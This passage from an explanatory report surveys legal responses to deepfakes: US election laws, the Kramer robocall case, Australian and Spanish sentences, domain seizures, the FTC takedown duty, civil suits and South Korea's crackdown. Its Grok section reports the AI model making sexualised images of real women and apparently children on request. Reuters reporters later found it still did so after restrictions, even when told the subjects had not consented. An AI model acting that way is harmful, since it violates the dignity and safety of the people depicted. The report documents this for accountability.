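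The two laws failed for different reasons. The judge found that AB 2839 discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, and barred the state from enforcing it against the people who had sued, according to Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025), a post on a conservative law blog. He also found it too vague and concluded that no part of it could be saved. The platform law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by Kohls's lawyers. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

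Minnesota's law has lasted longer. Since 2023 it has banned spreading a realistic deepfake shortly before an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result, and violations are a crime. Kohls and a state legislator challenged this law too, but in January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls labels his videos as parody, so the law probably didn't threaten him, and that the legislator had waited too long to sue. She did not decide whether the law is constitutional. X challenged the law separately in April 2025.

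Narrower laws would be easier to defend. A ban on lying about when or how to vote covers much less political argument than a ban on deceptive content about candidates, and it applies whether or not the liar used AI. But a jury can still acquit someone charged under an old law of this kind, as happened in New Hampshire.

### The fake Biden robocalls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election". Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording.

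Prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 of impersonating a candidate. Several counties had brought charges, and the courts combined them into one trial, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him on all counts.

The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional early place in that year's primary calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Kramer argued that this made the primary a meaningless straw poll, to which the voter suppression law did not apply. His lawyers also said he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not put himself on the ballot. According to Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls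 mimicking Biden* (2025), the jurors apparently agreed, though juries don't give reasons. Kramer also testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI.

Investigators had the script, the payment, the emails and Kramer's own account, and nobody disputed that the voice was fake, so none of the technical problems with deepfake evidence arose.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, had already fined Kramer $6 million for the same calls. It relied on a 2009 law against sending false caller ID information with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how Kramer made the calls appear to come from a number linked to a former state party chair who was campaigning for Biden. He found the number in public election filings and told investigators that using it was "a deliberate move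 by me". Under this law, it didn't matter whether the primary was official or whether Biden was a candidate.

Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued him. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. An acquittal doesn't prevent a civil claim, because claimants have to prove different things, and to a lower standard.

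| Forum | What had to be shown | Kramer's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State criminal court | Voter suppression or impersonation of a candidate, beyond reasonable doubt | Contested it at trial | Acquitted on all 22 counts |
| FCC | False caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm | No substantive reply | $6 million fine |
| Federal civil court | The voters' legal claims, to the civil standard | Did not appear | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide ban |

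Kramer contested only one of the three proceedings, the criminal trial. The civil judge ruled against him by default, so the damages don't show what would have happened if he had defended himself. He might have argued there, as he did at the criminal trial, that he meant the calls as a warning.

Kramer has also said he will pay neither the damages nor the fine. CyberScoop reported that he had 30 days to pay the fine before the FCC would ask the Justice Department to collect it. But the Supreme Court confirmed in June 2026 that an FCC fine isn't binding until the Justice Department sues and wins, with a new jury trial if the defendant wants one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the jury does not have to defer to the FCC's findings, and that the unpaid fine earns no interest until then. The department has five years from the order to sue, which gives it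 until September 2029, and it does not appear to have sued Kramer so far.

Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, did agree to pay $1 million to settle its own case with the FCC. As a telephone company with a continuing business, it needs to stay on reasonable terms with its regulator, while Kramer has much less reason to cooperate.

### Two Australian sentences

In October 2026 William Hamish Yeates became the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law. He had made and distributed explicit AI images of a teenage girl. The judge sentenced him to two years and three months but released him on a three-year recognisance order, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026). Under such an order, an offender promises to behave well and may have to serve the sentence if he doesn't.

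The judge found that Yeates had "no malicious motive". That finding affected only the punishment under the Australian law, but it might well have led to an acquittal under an offence like England's old one.

Antonio Rotondo, a Brisbane man, received a slightly shorter sentence of two years the month before, but he had already served it in prison while awaiting trial. While living in the Philippines, he had made fake nudes of women and girls, including high school students, and emailed some of them to a school. Police arrested him in October 2023 when he travelled to the Gold Coast. The federal deepfake law did not yet exist, so prosecutors used other offences. A jury found him guilty of 11 counts of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. He remains in custody on other charges, according to Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed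 over sexualised images* (2026).

The difference between the two outcomes is easier to justify than it appears from the headlines. Rotondo had many victims and had broken a court order to stop publishing the images. He told police that making deepfakes was "fun", and the judge said he had no remorse. But Yeates's lack of malice may be little comfort to the victim, because the images can spread just as far.

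Civil courts penalized Rotondo well before the jury decided whether he was guilty. In late 2023 he admitted breaching the court order and was fined $25,000 for contempt. In 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay another $343,500 in a case brought by Australia's online safety regulator.

Sentences in the United States can be far longer. Strahler received 15 years, but most of that term was for crimes other than publishing deepfakes. A fair comparison between countries would require sentences for the deepfake offence alone, but courts often impose one sentence for several crimes together.

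Individual cases are also a poor guide to typical sentences, because newspapers report the unusual ones. The CPS figures for West Yorkshire, where about three-quarters of convictions for intimate image abuse led to a custodial sentence, are a slightly better guide. But they cover one police area and don't separate real images from AI-made ones. They also mostly reflect the old law, which had a stricter test of intent, so the people convicted had probably behaved worse than many who could be convicted today. The share who go to prison may well be lower under the basic offence, which has a six-month maximum.

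### Defendants under 18

Many people who make sexual deepfakes are children, and the law generally treats them differently from adults. England and Wales can prosecute children from the age of 10, and Spain and South Korea from 14. Juvenile courts usually sit in private and put more weight on changing the child's behaviour than on punishment. Police and prosecutors can also use diversion, which means giving a child a warning or sending them on a course instead of taking the case to court.

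A case in the Spanish town of Almendralejo shows how a juvenile court can handle a large group of offenders. In September 2023, families discovered that boys had used an AI app to make fake nudes from local schoolgirls' social media photos and shared them on WhatsApp. The following summer, a youth court in Badajoz convicted 15 minors of 20 counts of creating child abuse images and 20 of offences against the girls' moral integrity. Each got a year of probation and had to attend classes on gender equality and the responsible use of technology. The court could not try anyone who had been under 14 at the time.

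The case took less than a year, which is quicker than most investigations described here. Police had an obvious place to look for suspects because the victims and offenders lived in the same town.

One argument against prosecuting children is that the available charges can be too severe. A 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate has made a sexual image of a real child, and in many places he would face the same charge as an adult abuser. A conviction could affect him for years, and in some American states he may have to register as a sex offender. Victims may also be less willing to speak up if they think a classmate could go to prison.

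Schools can act much faster than courts, by moving a boy to another class or expelling him, and they don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. But a school can't search a phone as the police can, or reliably find out who else has the pictures. It might also punish the wrong child, especially if it acts on rumours. And expulsion may send the boy to another school with the images still on his phone.

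South Korean schools received 434 reports of sexual deepfakes between January and early September 2024 and referred 350 of them (81%) to the police for investigation, according to education ministry figures that 백 and 박 cite. The reports involved 617 victims, 588 of them students.

Students there seem to want both education and punishment. In a ministry survey, 85.5% chose education and awareness as a way to prevent sexual deepfakes, and 79.8% chose quick and certain punishment. When asked what help victims need, 85.0% chose removing the images and 74.2% chose a fast investigation. 백 and 박 argue that most young people already know that making these images is a crime and hurts the victim, so lessons that only repeat this may achieve little. They want schools to teach classmates how to help a victim instead of passing the pictures on.

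The case for involving the police is stronger than the case for a criminal conviction. Officers can secure phones and find copies before the images spread further, and prosecutors can still choose diversion afterwards. Diversion makes less sense for a teenager who blackmails a victim or carries on after a warning.

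## Can regulators, lawsuits and website seizures do what prosecutions cannot?

Regulators, civil courts and website seizures can get images taken offline without proof of who made them, and many prosecutions fail for lack of that proof. But they seldom punish the person responsible, and closed sites can reopen.

### How police seize a domain

A domain name is the address people type to reach a website. For each ending, such as .com, a company called a registry keeps a master list that directs visitors to the right computers. To seize a domain, investigators get a warrant and have the registry, or the company that sold the name, change the domain's entry. Visitors then see a government notice instead of the site.

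An American company runs the .com registry, so a US court can seize a .com address even if the owner and the server are both abroad. It cannot do the same to an address whose registry is run from Russia. Seizing a domain also does not remove the website's files. An operator who still has them can reopen at a new address, though old links and search results will not lead there.

To get a federal warrant to seize a website's domain, investigators need only show probable cause to believe that someone is using it to commit a crime. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the owner usually has no chance to object beforehand. Under the Take It Down Act, permanent forfeiture is part of a convicted offender's sentence, but investigators with a warrant can seize the domain long before any trial.

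### CFake

US federal agencies first seized domains under the Act in June 2026, when they took CFake and SOCFake (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). The Paris prosecutor's office counted more than 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people on the site, which had nearly 4 million views a month (Parquet de Paris, 2026).

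The site dates from 2007, long before today's AI tools, and its landing page described the pictures as retouched and altered photos. Many were therefore probably made with ordinary editing software, and neither government says how many involved AI.

One of the women told a federal investigator in February that the images were fake, that she had not consented and that they had caused her psychological harm, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Her account covered much of what the Act requires, including harm, which matters because a site that sells advertising might say it never intended any.

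The case also led to an arrest, because investigators had evidence beyond the domain. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who seized a server in the United States and sent it to Paris with other evidence on 5 May, without waiting for a formal request. French police arrested a 47-year-old IT specialist in Nice on 10 June, 36 days later. By comparison, mutual legal assistance from the United States has typically taken about ten months. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* credits the Budapest Convention's powers to preserve, obtain and seize electronic evidence.

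Police also seized cryptocurrency worth €48,521, which prosecutors say came from advertising on the site. The more serious of the two charges, running a platform that enables illegal transactions, carries up to seven years in prison. The other is complicity in distributing deepfakes, which carries up to three years when committed online. The trial was due to begin on 7 July, but the verdict does not appear to have been widely reported.

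American and French authorities used the same combination again in October. They seized two domains that sold hacked intimate images, including CSAM, and arrested the suspected administrator in northern France, according to Newsroom America's *US and French Authorities Seize NudeLeaksTeens Domains, Arrest Suspect in Northern France* (2026). Those images were stolen rather than AI-made.

### The twelve sites in Manhattan

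On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized the domains of 12 sites selling sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, most of them women in public life. His office's *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) calls this the largest known seizure of AI-generated celebrity deepfake sites. It may be the largest by number of sites, but CFake showed more than ten times as many people.

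Lane (2026) reported in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites* that the investigation began with one woman's complaint. When Bragg announced the seizures, prosecutors had charged nobody, and he would not say whether they planned to. He said he was interested in "the infrastructure of crime", starting with the people who host the material.

Charges would be much harder to prove than the case for a seizure. The seizures rest on a New York misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in jail, that requires intent to harm the person's emotional, financial or physical welfare. A man who sells deepfakes of an actress he has never met could say he only wanted the money. Anyone who only hosted other people's videos could also invoke Section 230, which limits state criminal law as well as civil claims. It doesn't limit federal criminal law, so federal charges would be easier to bring.

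Bragg said his office can act as long as a site is "accessible from Manhattan" (Cole, 2026, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*). Taken literally, that covers nearly every public website in the world. New York courts can generally try a crime if part of it happened in the state, and in some cases if it was likely to cause harm there. Prosecutors would have a much stronger claim if a victim lived in Manhattan or a customer bought a video there than if people there could merely open the site. In civil cases, American courts have usually refused to hear claims against out-of-state websites when the only local connection was that people could open the site.

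There is a good argument for a broad rule. A deepfake harms a woman wherever her colleagues can see it, and she can't be expected to find out where the server is. But every other local prosecutor could claim the same power. A prosecutor in a state that bans abortion could use it against a site that explains how to get one. No defendant has had a chance to test Bragg's position at trial, and the owners of these sites would have to identify themselves to challenge it.

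It is also unclear whether any of the sites have returned. The office promised to watch for them under new domains. *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* (Greig, 2026) reports that the office did not release the sites' names, although Bragg mentioned a few at his press conference. Without a full list, outsiders can't easily check whether the sites are back. Bragg said many similar sites were still running.

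Local prosecutors had seized domains in fraud cases before. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office seized 140 domains linked to a fake cryptocurrency investment scheme. It also took control of the fraudsters' mail server, which cut them off from their contact lists. Prosecutors did not say the scheme involved AI.

### Motherless went offline for less than two weeks

Dutch prosecutors took the contents of a server used by Motherless, a pornography site that had about 62 million visitors a month, but not its domain, and the site soon came back. Motherless allegedly hosted real videos of women whom men had drugged or abused in their sleep. The case doesn't concern deepfakes, but prosecutors would face the same technical problem with a deepfake site.

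The Dutch hotline Offlimits received nearly 142 reports about the site Motherless in 2026, covering some 12,000 videos, according to DutchNews' *Prosecutors take Dutch-hosted abuse site Motherless offline* (2026). The Dutch consumer and markets regulator said it had no power to remove content. In early May, after journalists reported that a Dutch company hosted the site, prosecutors ordered the company to hand over the drives and copies of the servers, and the site went down that evening.

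The site was online again by 20 May. The operators still had the domain, so they needed only another server and a copy of the files. Prosecutors told NL Times (*Prosecutors*, 2026) that distributing such footage is not a crime in the Netherlands, and that they were trying to identify the men who committed the rapes. The drives could help them do that even though the site returned. The site's operators say they have since improved moderation.

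### What the FTC has done since May

To use the US takedown duty, a victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and says she did not consent to it. If the image is still up 48 hours later, she can report the platform on a dedicated FTC website, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The FTC can then seek a penalty from the company, but it may not take up her case.

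The FTC's enforcement has so far consisted mainly of letters. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, of their duties, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). After enforcement began, the FTC warned 12 companies offering nudification tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal.

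These letters make a later case easier, though they are not findings of guilt. The FTC's template cites the part of the FTC Act that allows civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. To win those penalties, the government has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was prohibited, which is hard for a company to deny if it ignored a warning letter.

If a platform ignored 100 valid requests and a court treated each as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $5.3 million. That could close a small site, if the FTC could find its owner. It would be a minor expense for Meta, though bad publicity might cost more.

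The FTC does not appear to have brought a case under the Act so far. This could mean that platforms obey the law, that the FTC is still investigating or that it has other priorities. The FTC says it is monitoring compliance, but it does not seem to have published the number of complaints or the share of requests that platforms meet on time, so there is no good measure of whether the duty is working.

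The duty also fits nudification tools badly. Dupree and colleagues note that the FTC has not yet clarified which services count as covered platforms. A site where people post pictures clearly counts, but a tool that makes a fake nude for one customer and shows it to nobody else may not. Even if it does, the woman in the picture is unlikely to know there is anything to report.

### Does a 48-hour deadline remove lawful pictures?

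Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, have warned that platforms will remove lawful material. They point out that a platform may have to pay a penalty for leaving up an illegal image but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. A moderator with thousands of requests and two days to answer them will therefore tend to remove anything doubtful.

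False takedown notices under the Take It Down Act could harm a performer whose former partner reports videos she chose to publish, or a journalist whose evidence of wrongdoing involves nudity. US copyright law has a similar takedown system, but unlike the Act, it lets people object when their posts are removed and have them restored, and it penalises anyone who knowingly sends a false notice.

Copyright takedowns are the best evidence that such systems make mistakes. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly 30% of the requests in a large sample were of questionable validity. But copyright owners had sent most of those requests automatically. The person shown, or someone acting for her, must sign a request under the Take It Down Act, so the error rate for intimate images could be much lower.

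Supporters of the deadline reply that platforms often did nothing without one. For a 2024 study, *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright infringement and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported under copyright law within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

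That experiment was small and covered one platform, but the difference is so large that chance can't explain it. X could evidently act within 48 hours and did so when it had a legal reason to. Delay also does more damage here than with most illegal content, because people can save and share the picture while the platform decides.

The case for a short deadline is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify leaving out the protections in copyright law. A platform could hide an image within 48 hours and let the person who posted it object afterwards, so the victim would lose nothing while someone checked. Nobody seems to have measured wrongful removals under the Act yet. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving every request a tracking number. If platforms did this and published what happened to each request, researchers could count both missed deadlines and wrongful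 removals.

### San Francisco's suit against nudification sites

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, who were in California, New Mexico, the UK and Estonia. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. California lets a city attorney sue a business for unlawful practices on behalf of the public, so no victim had to come forward. The city has to prove its claims only to the civil standard.

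Chiu's office traced operators partly through the search engines and payment companies the sites relied on, as ABC7 News reported in *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. By June 2025, ten sites had closed. One company, Briver LLC, agreed to a permanent injunction and a $100,000 penalty, according to *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025).

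The injunction may matter more than the penalty. It bans the company and its owners from running any site that makes non-consensual deepfake pornography, so they can't lawfully start again under another domain. Seizing a domain doesn't impose such a ban. If Briver's two sites were as busy as the average site in the lawsuit, the penalty came to less than half a cent per visit over those six months. The city announced an agreement to pay, but that doesn't mean it has received the money.

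Companies can also sue people who misuse their services. Microsoft took action against six developers over the use of its AI services to make sexual images of celebrities and other explicit content, Greig reports. Unlike most victims, Microsoft had its own records of how people used the service.

Victims can also sue. Since 2022, US federal law has let people sue someone who shares a real intimate image of them without consent, and they can recover up to $150,000 without proving a financial loss. It is less clear whether the law covers deepfakes. Victims also need to know whom to sue, usually have to pay a lawyer, and can collect damages only if the defendant has money.

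### The penalty against Rotondo

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order a person to remove an intimate image and ask a court to penalise them if they refuse. Antonio Rotondo dismissed its removal notice, saying he did not live in Australia. The regulator could not make him obey until he travelled to Queensland.

The Federal Court ordered him to pay a A$343,500 penalty in September 2025, nearly two years after the regulator began its case. The money is owed to the Australian government, not to his victims. The order doesn't show whether he has paid, and he may have little money after long periods in custody.

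In Rotondo's case, the financial penalty probably mattered less than the earlier court order to stop publishing, because breaking such an order is contempt of court and can lead to prison. A regulator can therefore put real pressure on an individual, but only once he is within reach of the court's officers.

### Grok in January 2026

Regulators can have a much larger effect when an AI company makes the images itself. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X began asking its AI model, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and Grok's account publicly posted the results in reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

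On 9 January, X restricted image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Less than a week later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then several governments had threatened action, and Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. No court had ruled against the company, and no regulator had fined it.

In Britain, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Ofcom could investigate the images on X, but said the Act did not let it investigate images made in the separate Grok app. The data protection regulator began its own inquiry in February.

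The European Commission also opened an inquiry into X in January. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover for failing to properly assess and reduce the risks of its service. French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation that prosecutors had widened to include sexual deepfakes.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded in a letter that xAI, Grok's developer, stop making and distributing such images. Federal takedown rules offered no remedy yet because platforms did not have to comply with them until May.

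None of these authorities had announced a penalty by mid-February 2026, though some of the investigations may have ended since. Such cases tend to be slow. In December 2023, the Commission opened an earlier case against X over other parts of the Digital Services Act, and it took two years to impose a €120 million fine.

Grok's restrictions came much faster than any ruling could have, but they had gaps. Reuters reporters who tested the chatbot after the changes found that it still produced sexualised pictures of people, even when told that the subjects had not consented. A formal decision can require a company to fix such failures and prove that it has. Without one, the authorities depend largely on the company's account of what it has changed.

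### How the tools compare

| Tool | What the authorities must show | Speed in these cases | Reach abroad | What the victim gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain seizure | Probable cause, for a US federal warrant | About four months from the victim's interview to the CFake seizure | Strong for .com, weak for endings run by uncooperative countries | The site disappears from that address |
| Server seizure | Grounds to seize evidence of a crime | Motherless closed the same evening and returned within two weeks | Only where the server is, unless another country helps | Possible evidence, and a brief closure |
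| Takedown duty | A valid request and no removal in time | 48 hours if the platform obeys | Good for large platforms, poor for anonymous sites | Removal of the image she reported |
| Civil suit by a city or regulator | That the claim is more likely true than not | About ten months in San Francisco, nearly two years for Rotondo | Depends on finding the defendant or their assets | Sometimes a ban on future sites, but usually no money |
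| Action against an AI provider | A breach of safety, data protection or consumer law | Grok changed in about two weeks, but formal decisions take far longer | Good if the provider wants to keep doing business there | Fewer new images, while existing ones may stay online |

A takedown request is usually a victim's best first step because it is free and quick and requires no investigation. It works least well against a site that exists to publish such images and ignores her requests, which may be where she needs it most. A prosecutor who seizes that site's domain can help thousands of women at once, including those who never knew their images were there.

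Fast removal can also make a later prosecution harder, because the platform may delete the post and its records before police ask for them. A victim who may want a prosecution should save the details of the post before she asks the platform to remove it.

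## Does more enforcement reduce the abuse?

More enforcement probably reduces the abuse somewhat if offenders come to expect to be caught, but the evidence is thin. The best test so far is South Korea, where recorded sexual deepfake offences fell by about a quarter in 2026, after two years of mass arrests. Closing the websites that offenders use has usually had a smaller or shorter-lived effect.

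### Being caught matters more than the sentence

Deterrence theory holds that people commit fewer crimes when they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the main review of the research, concluded that the evidence that certainty deters crime is far more consistent than the evidence that severity does. Nagin noted that nearly all the studies supporting certainty concern the chance that police catch the offender, rather than the chance of conviction afterwards.

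The severity of punishment still has some effect. In 2006 Italy released thousands of prisoners early, on the condition that anyone who reoffended within five years would serve the rest of the old sentence as well as the new one. *The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) found that people with more time left on their old sentences were less likely to reoffend.

More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the crime. *Classical deterrence theory revisited* (Abramovaite et al., 2023) compared 41 police force areas in England and Wales over several years. Higher detection rates reduced theft and burglary but not violence, and longer sentences reduced only burglary. None of this research covers deepfakes. A man who sells them may be more likely to weigh the risks as a burglar does than a man who wants to humiliate his former partner.

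A long maximum sentence adds little when few cases get to court, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a man shares a deepfake of one woman, with a 20% chance that she finds out and reports it, a 5% chance that the report leads to a charge (close to Refuge's 4.8% for England and Wales), and a 75% chance that the charge leads to a conviction. His chance of a conviction is then 0.75% (0.20 × 0.05 × 0.75), or about one in 133. If people convicted of the offence serve six months on average, he would serve an average of about 1.4 days in prison for each deepfake he shares.

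| Scenario (all figures assumed) | Chance of conviction | Expected time in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75% | 1.4 days |
| Time served doubles to a year | 0.75% | 2.7 days |
| Time served rises by two years | 0.75% | 6.8 days |
| Reporting rises to 40% and the charge rate to 20% | 6% | 11 days |

South Korea raised its maximum sentence by two years in 2024. Even if every convicted offender served all of that extra time, it would add only about five and a half days to an offender's expected time in prison at these odds. The actual increase is smaller because few offenders receive the maximum. Courts would have to impose four years instead of six months to match the last row of the table through sentencing alone.

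The risk of conviction is much greater for someone with many victims. If he targets 50 women, and each case has an independent 0.75% chance of ending in a conviction, he has a 31% chance of being convicted at least once.

Deterrence depends on the risk people think they face, which may be quite different from the real one. 백 and 박 describe South Korean offenders who, before 2024, were sure that they wouldn't be caught and that any punishment would be light. They had some reason to think so. In 2023 police suspended 38% of their investigations into the deepfake offence, compared with 11% for digital sex crimes as a whole. In the four years after the offence took effect in June 2020, courts dealt with only 87 defendants, sending 24 to prison and giving 34 suspended sentences.

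### The South Korean campaign

Police began a nationwide crackdown on 28 August 2024, after the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where members shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Specialist cyber teams at city and provincial police agencies led the investigations. Over the next few months, lawmakers made it a crime to possess or watch such material. They also let officers go undercover in cases with adult victims, which had previously been allowed only when the victims were children. In child cases, officers could now start some covert inquiries and get approval afterwards.

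Police arrested 506 deepfake sexual crime suspects in the first ten months of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year*. Of these, 411 were teenagers, including 78 who were too young for criminal punishment.

Police then widened the campaign to all online sex crimes, most of which don't involve AI. Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025) gives the results for the year to October 2025. 김's *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (2026) gives those for the following year.

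| Online sex crimes, year to October | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 3,270 | 4,413 | 4,411 |
| Cases cleared | 2,273 | 3,411 | 3,267 |
| Clearance rate | 69.5% | 77.3% | 74.1% |
| People booked | 2,406 | 3,557 | 3,430 |
| People detained | – | 221 | 148 |
| *Reported cases by type* | | | |
| Sexual deepfakes | – | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| CSAM | – | 1,513 | 1,314 |
| Illegal filming | – | 857 | 1,115 |
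| Other illegal sexual content | – | 490 | 814 |

The 1,553 deepfake cases in 2025 are 35.2% of the 4,413 cases reported. Some accounts describe the 1,553 as cases that police detected, but the four types add up to the reported total, not to the 3,411 cases cleared. A wider police count, which includes deepfakes of children that fall under the child protection law, is 1,827 cases. Police cleared 1,462 of the 1,827, or 80%.

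Clearance figures don't show how many suspects prosecutors charged or courts convicted, and police held only 6% of the people they booked in 2025. Still, if Nagin is right that the chance of being caught matters most, an 80% clearance rate is high enough that deterrence ought to be visible. But that rate covers only cases police knew about, so an offender whose victim never finds out is much less likely to be caught than the rate implies.

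Teenagers made up 61.8% of the deepfake suspects in the year to October 2025, The Korea Herald reported, and 59% in the following year.

In 2026 police also went after buyers and website operators. They caught a man in his twenties who had advertised on social media since 2023 that he would turn photos of acquaintances into sexual videos. They then booked 112 of his customers, all men. The seller had continued until February 2026, about 18 months into the crackdown, so news of mass arrests evidently didn't deter him. Police also caught 38 people who ran illegal sites, froze about 3.35 billion won in suspected proceeds, and shut down or wiped more than 70 sites.

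### Did offending fall?

Recorded deepfake offences fell from 1,603 in the first ten months of 2025 to 1,176 in the same months of 2026. Police credit heavier penalties and the government's wider response. The table shows 1,168 offences for all of 2026, fewer than the ten-month count. Police may have used different definitions, but both counts fell by about a quarter.

The increase in police effort makes the fall more convincing. Police ran 879 undercover operations in the latest campaign, more than three times as many as the year before. An officer who joins a chat room finds offences that no victim has reported, so extra undercover work would normally raise the number of recorded offences.

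The timing also fits the research on certainty of punishment slightly better than it fits the police's emphasis on penalties. Longer sentences came in during autumn 2024, but recorded offences stayed high through 2025 and fell only after a year of mass arrests.

However, the figures for 2025 may have been unusually high. When the Telegram rooms became national news, many people checked whether they were victims, and some presumably reported deepfakes made months or years earlier. At one point in 2024, police received an average of 17.57 reports a day. 백 and 박 write that the issue received less attention during the political crisis after the declaration of martial law that December. With less publicity, reports could have fallen in 2026 even if the number of offences had not.

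Offenders may also have become harder to detect. Police and experts believe some have moved from open Telegram channels to small private groups. If so, fewer victims would learn what had happened to them.

Whether deepfake crime appears to have risen or fallen depends largely on the starting year. Police received 180 reports of deepfake offences in 2023 and 964 in 2024. The campaign figures come from a different count, but the 2026 total is still several times the level before the scandal. Different starting years may explain why police told a forum in August 2026 that deepfake crime had grown sharply, as 서울신문's *디지털 성착취, 사전대응 필요”…AI시대 ‘패러다임 변화’ 목소리* (2026) reports, then announced a fall less than three months later.

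Other online sex crimes rose overall. Between the two campaign years, CSAM cases fell by 13%, but illegal filming cases rose by 30% and other illegal sexual content cases by 66%. The total, including deepfakes, was almost unchanged. Some offenders may have switched to other kinds of abuse, or police may have looked harder for those crimes.

Arrest figures are a poor measure of crime because they depend heavily on what police do. The undercover operations led to 877 arrests, about a quarter of everyone booked in the latest campaign. One seller's customer records led to another 112. From March 2026, police also opened 165 investigations using leads from abroad, including some from the American clearing house NCMEC, and caught 70 people.

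Arrests also sped up during the year. Police had booked 1,506 people after six months, according to 뉴스토마토's *경찰, 사이버성폭력 1506명 검거…피의자 70% 이상 10·20대* (2026), and they booked another 1,924 in the remaining five and a half. This increase alone does not show that offending rose by a similar amount.

Figures from victim support services don't depend on police in the same way, but they have a similar problem. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports that 3,052 people aged 19 or under sought help from the national support centre in 2025, up from 111 in 2018. The centre's support actions rose from about 33,000 to more than 352,000 over the same period, and over 90% of them were requests to remove material. One victim can need hundreds of removal requests, so that total also depends on how much work the staff do. The figures cover all digital sex crime and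 stop before the fall that police reported for 2026. The centre helped 1,807 victims of deepfakes in 2024, and comparable numbers for 2025 and 2026 would help check the police count.

Japan offers a rough comparison with South Korea. Tuoi Tre News' *Child sexual deepfakes more than double in Japan in 1st half* (2026) reports that Japanese police recorded more than twice as many cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. South Korea's decline is more impressive if the technology was pushing numbers up across the region. But Japan had no scandal in 2024 to inflate its earlier figures, and its count covers only children.

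Offending in South Korea probably fell in 2026, though by less than 26%. The best way to find out would be an anonymous annual survey asking students whether anyone had made a sexual deepfake of them and whether they had made one themselves.

### What happened when police closed DDoS-for-hire sites

Police can also try to reduce abuse by closing the services that offenders rely on. The best evidence on this comes from DDoS attacks, which overload a website or home internet connection with traffic. Some sites sell these attacks for a few dollars a month. Monitoring systems can count the attacks directly, whether or not a victim complains, but nobody can do that for deepfakes.

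In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the largest operation against these sites up to that point. On 14 December 2022, police in several countries seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 biggest services, about half of all those then operating, and they seized 13 more domains in May 2023. The researchers combined millions of attack records from three monitoring systems with the sites' own attack counts and records of people who tried to visit the seized domains. Some of the researchers had helped police choose the targets, so they were not fully independent of the operation.

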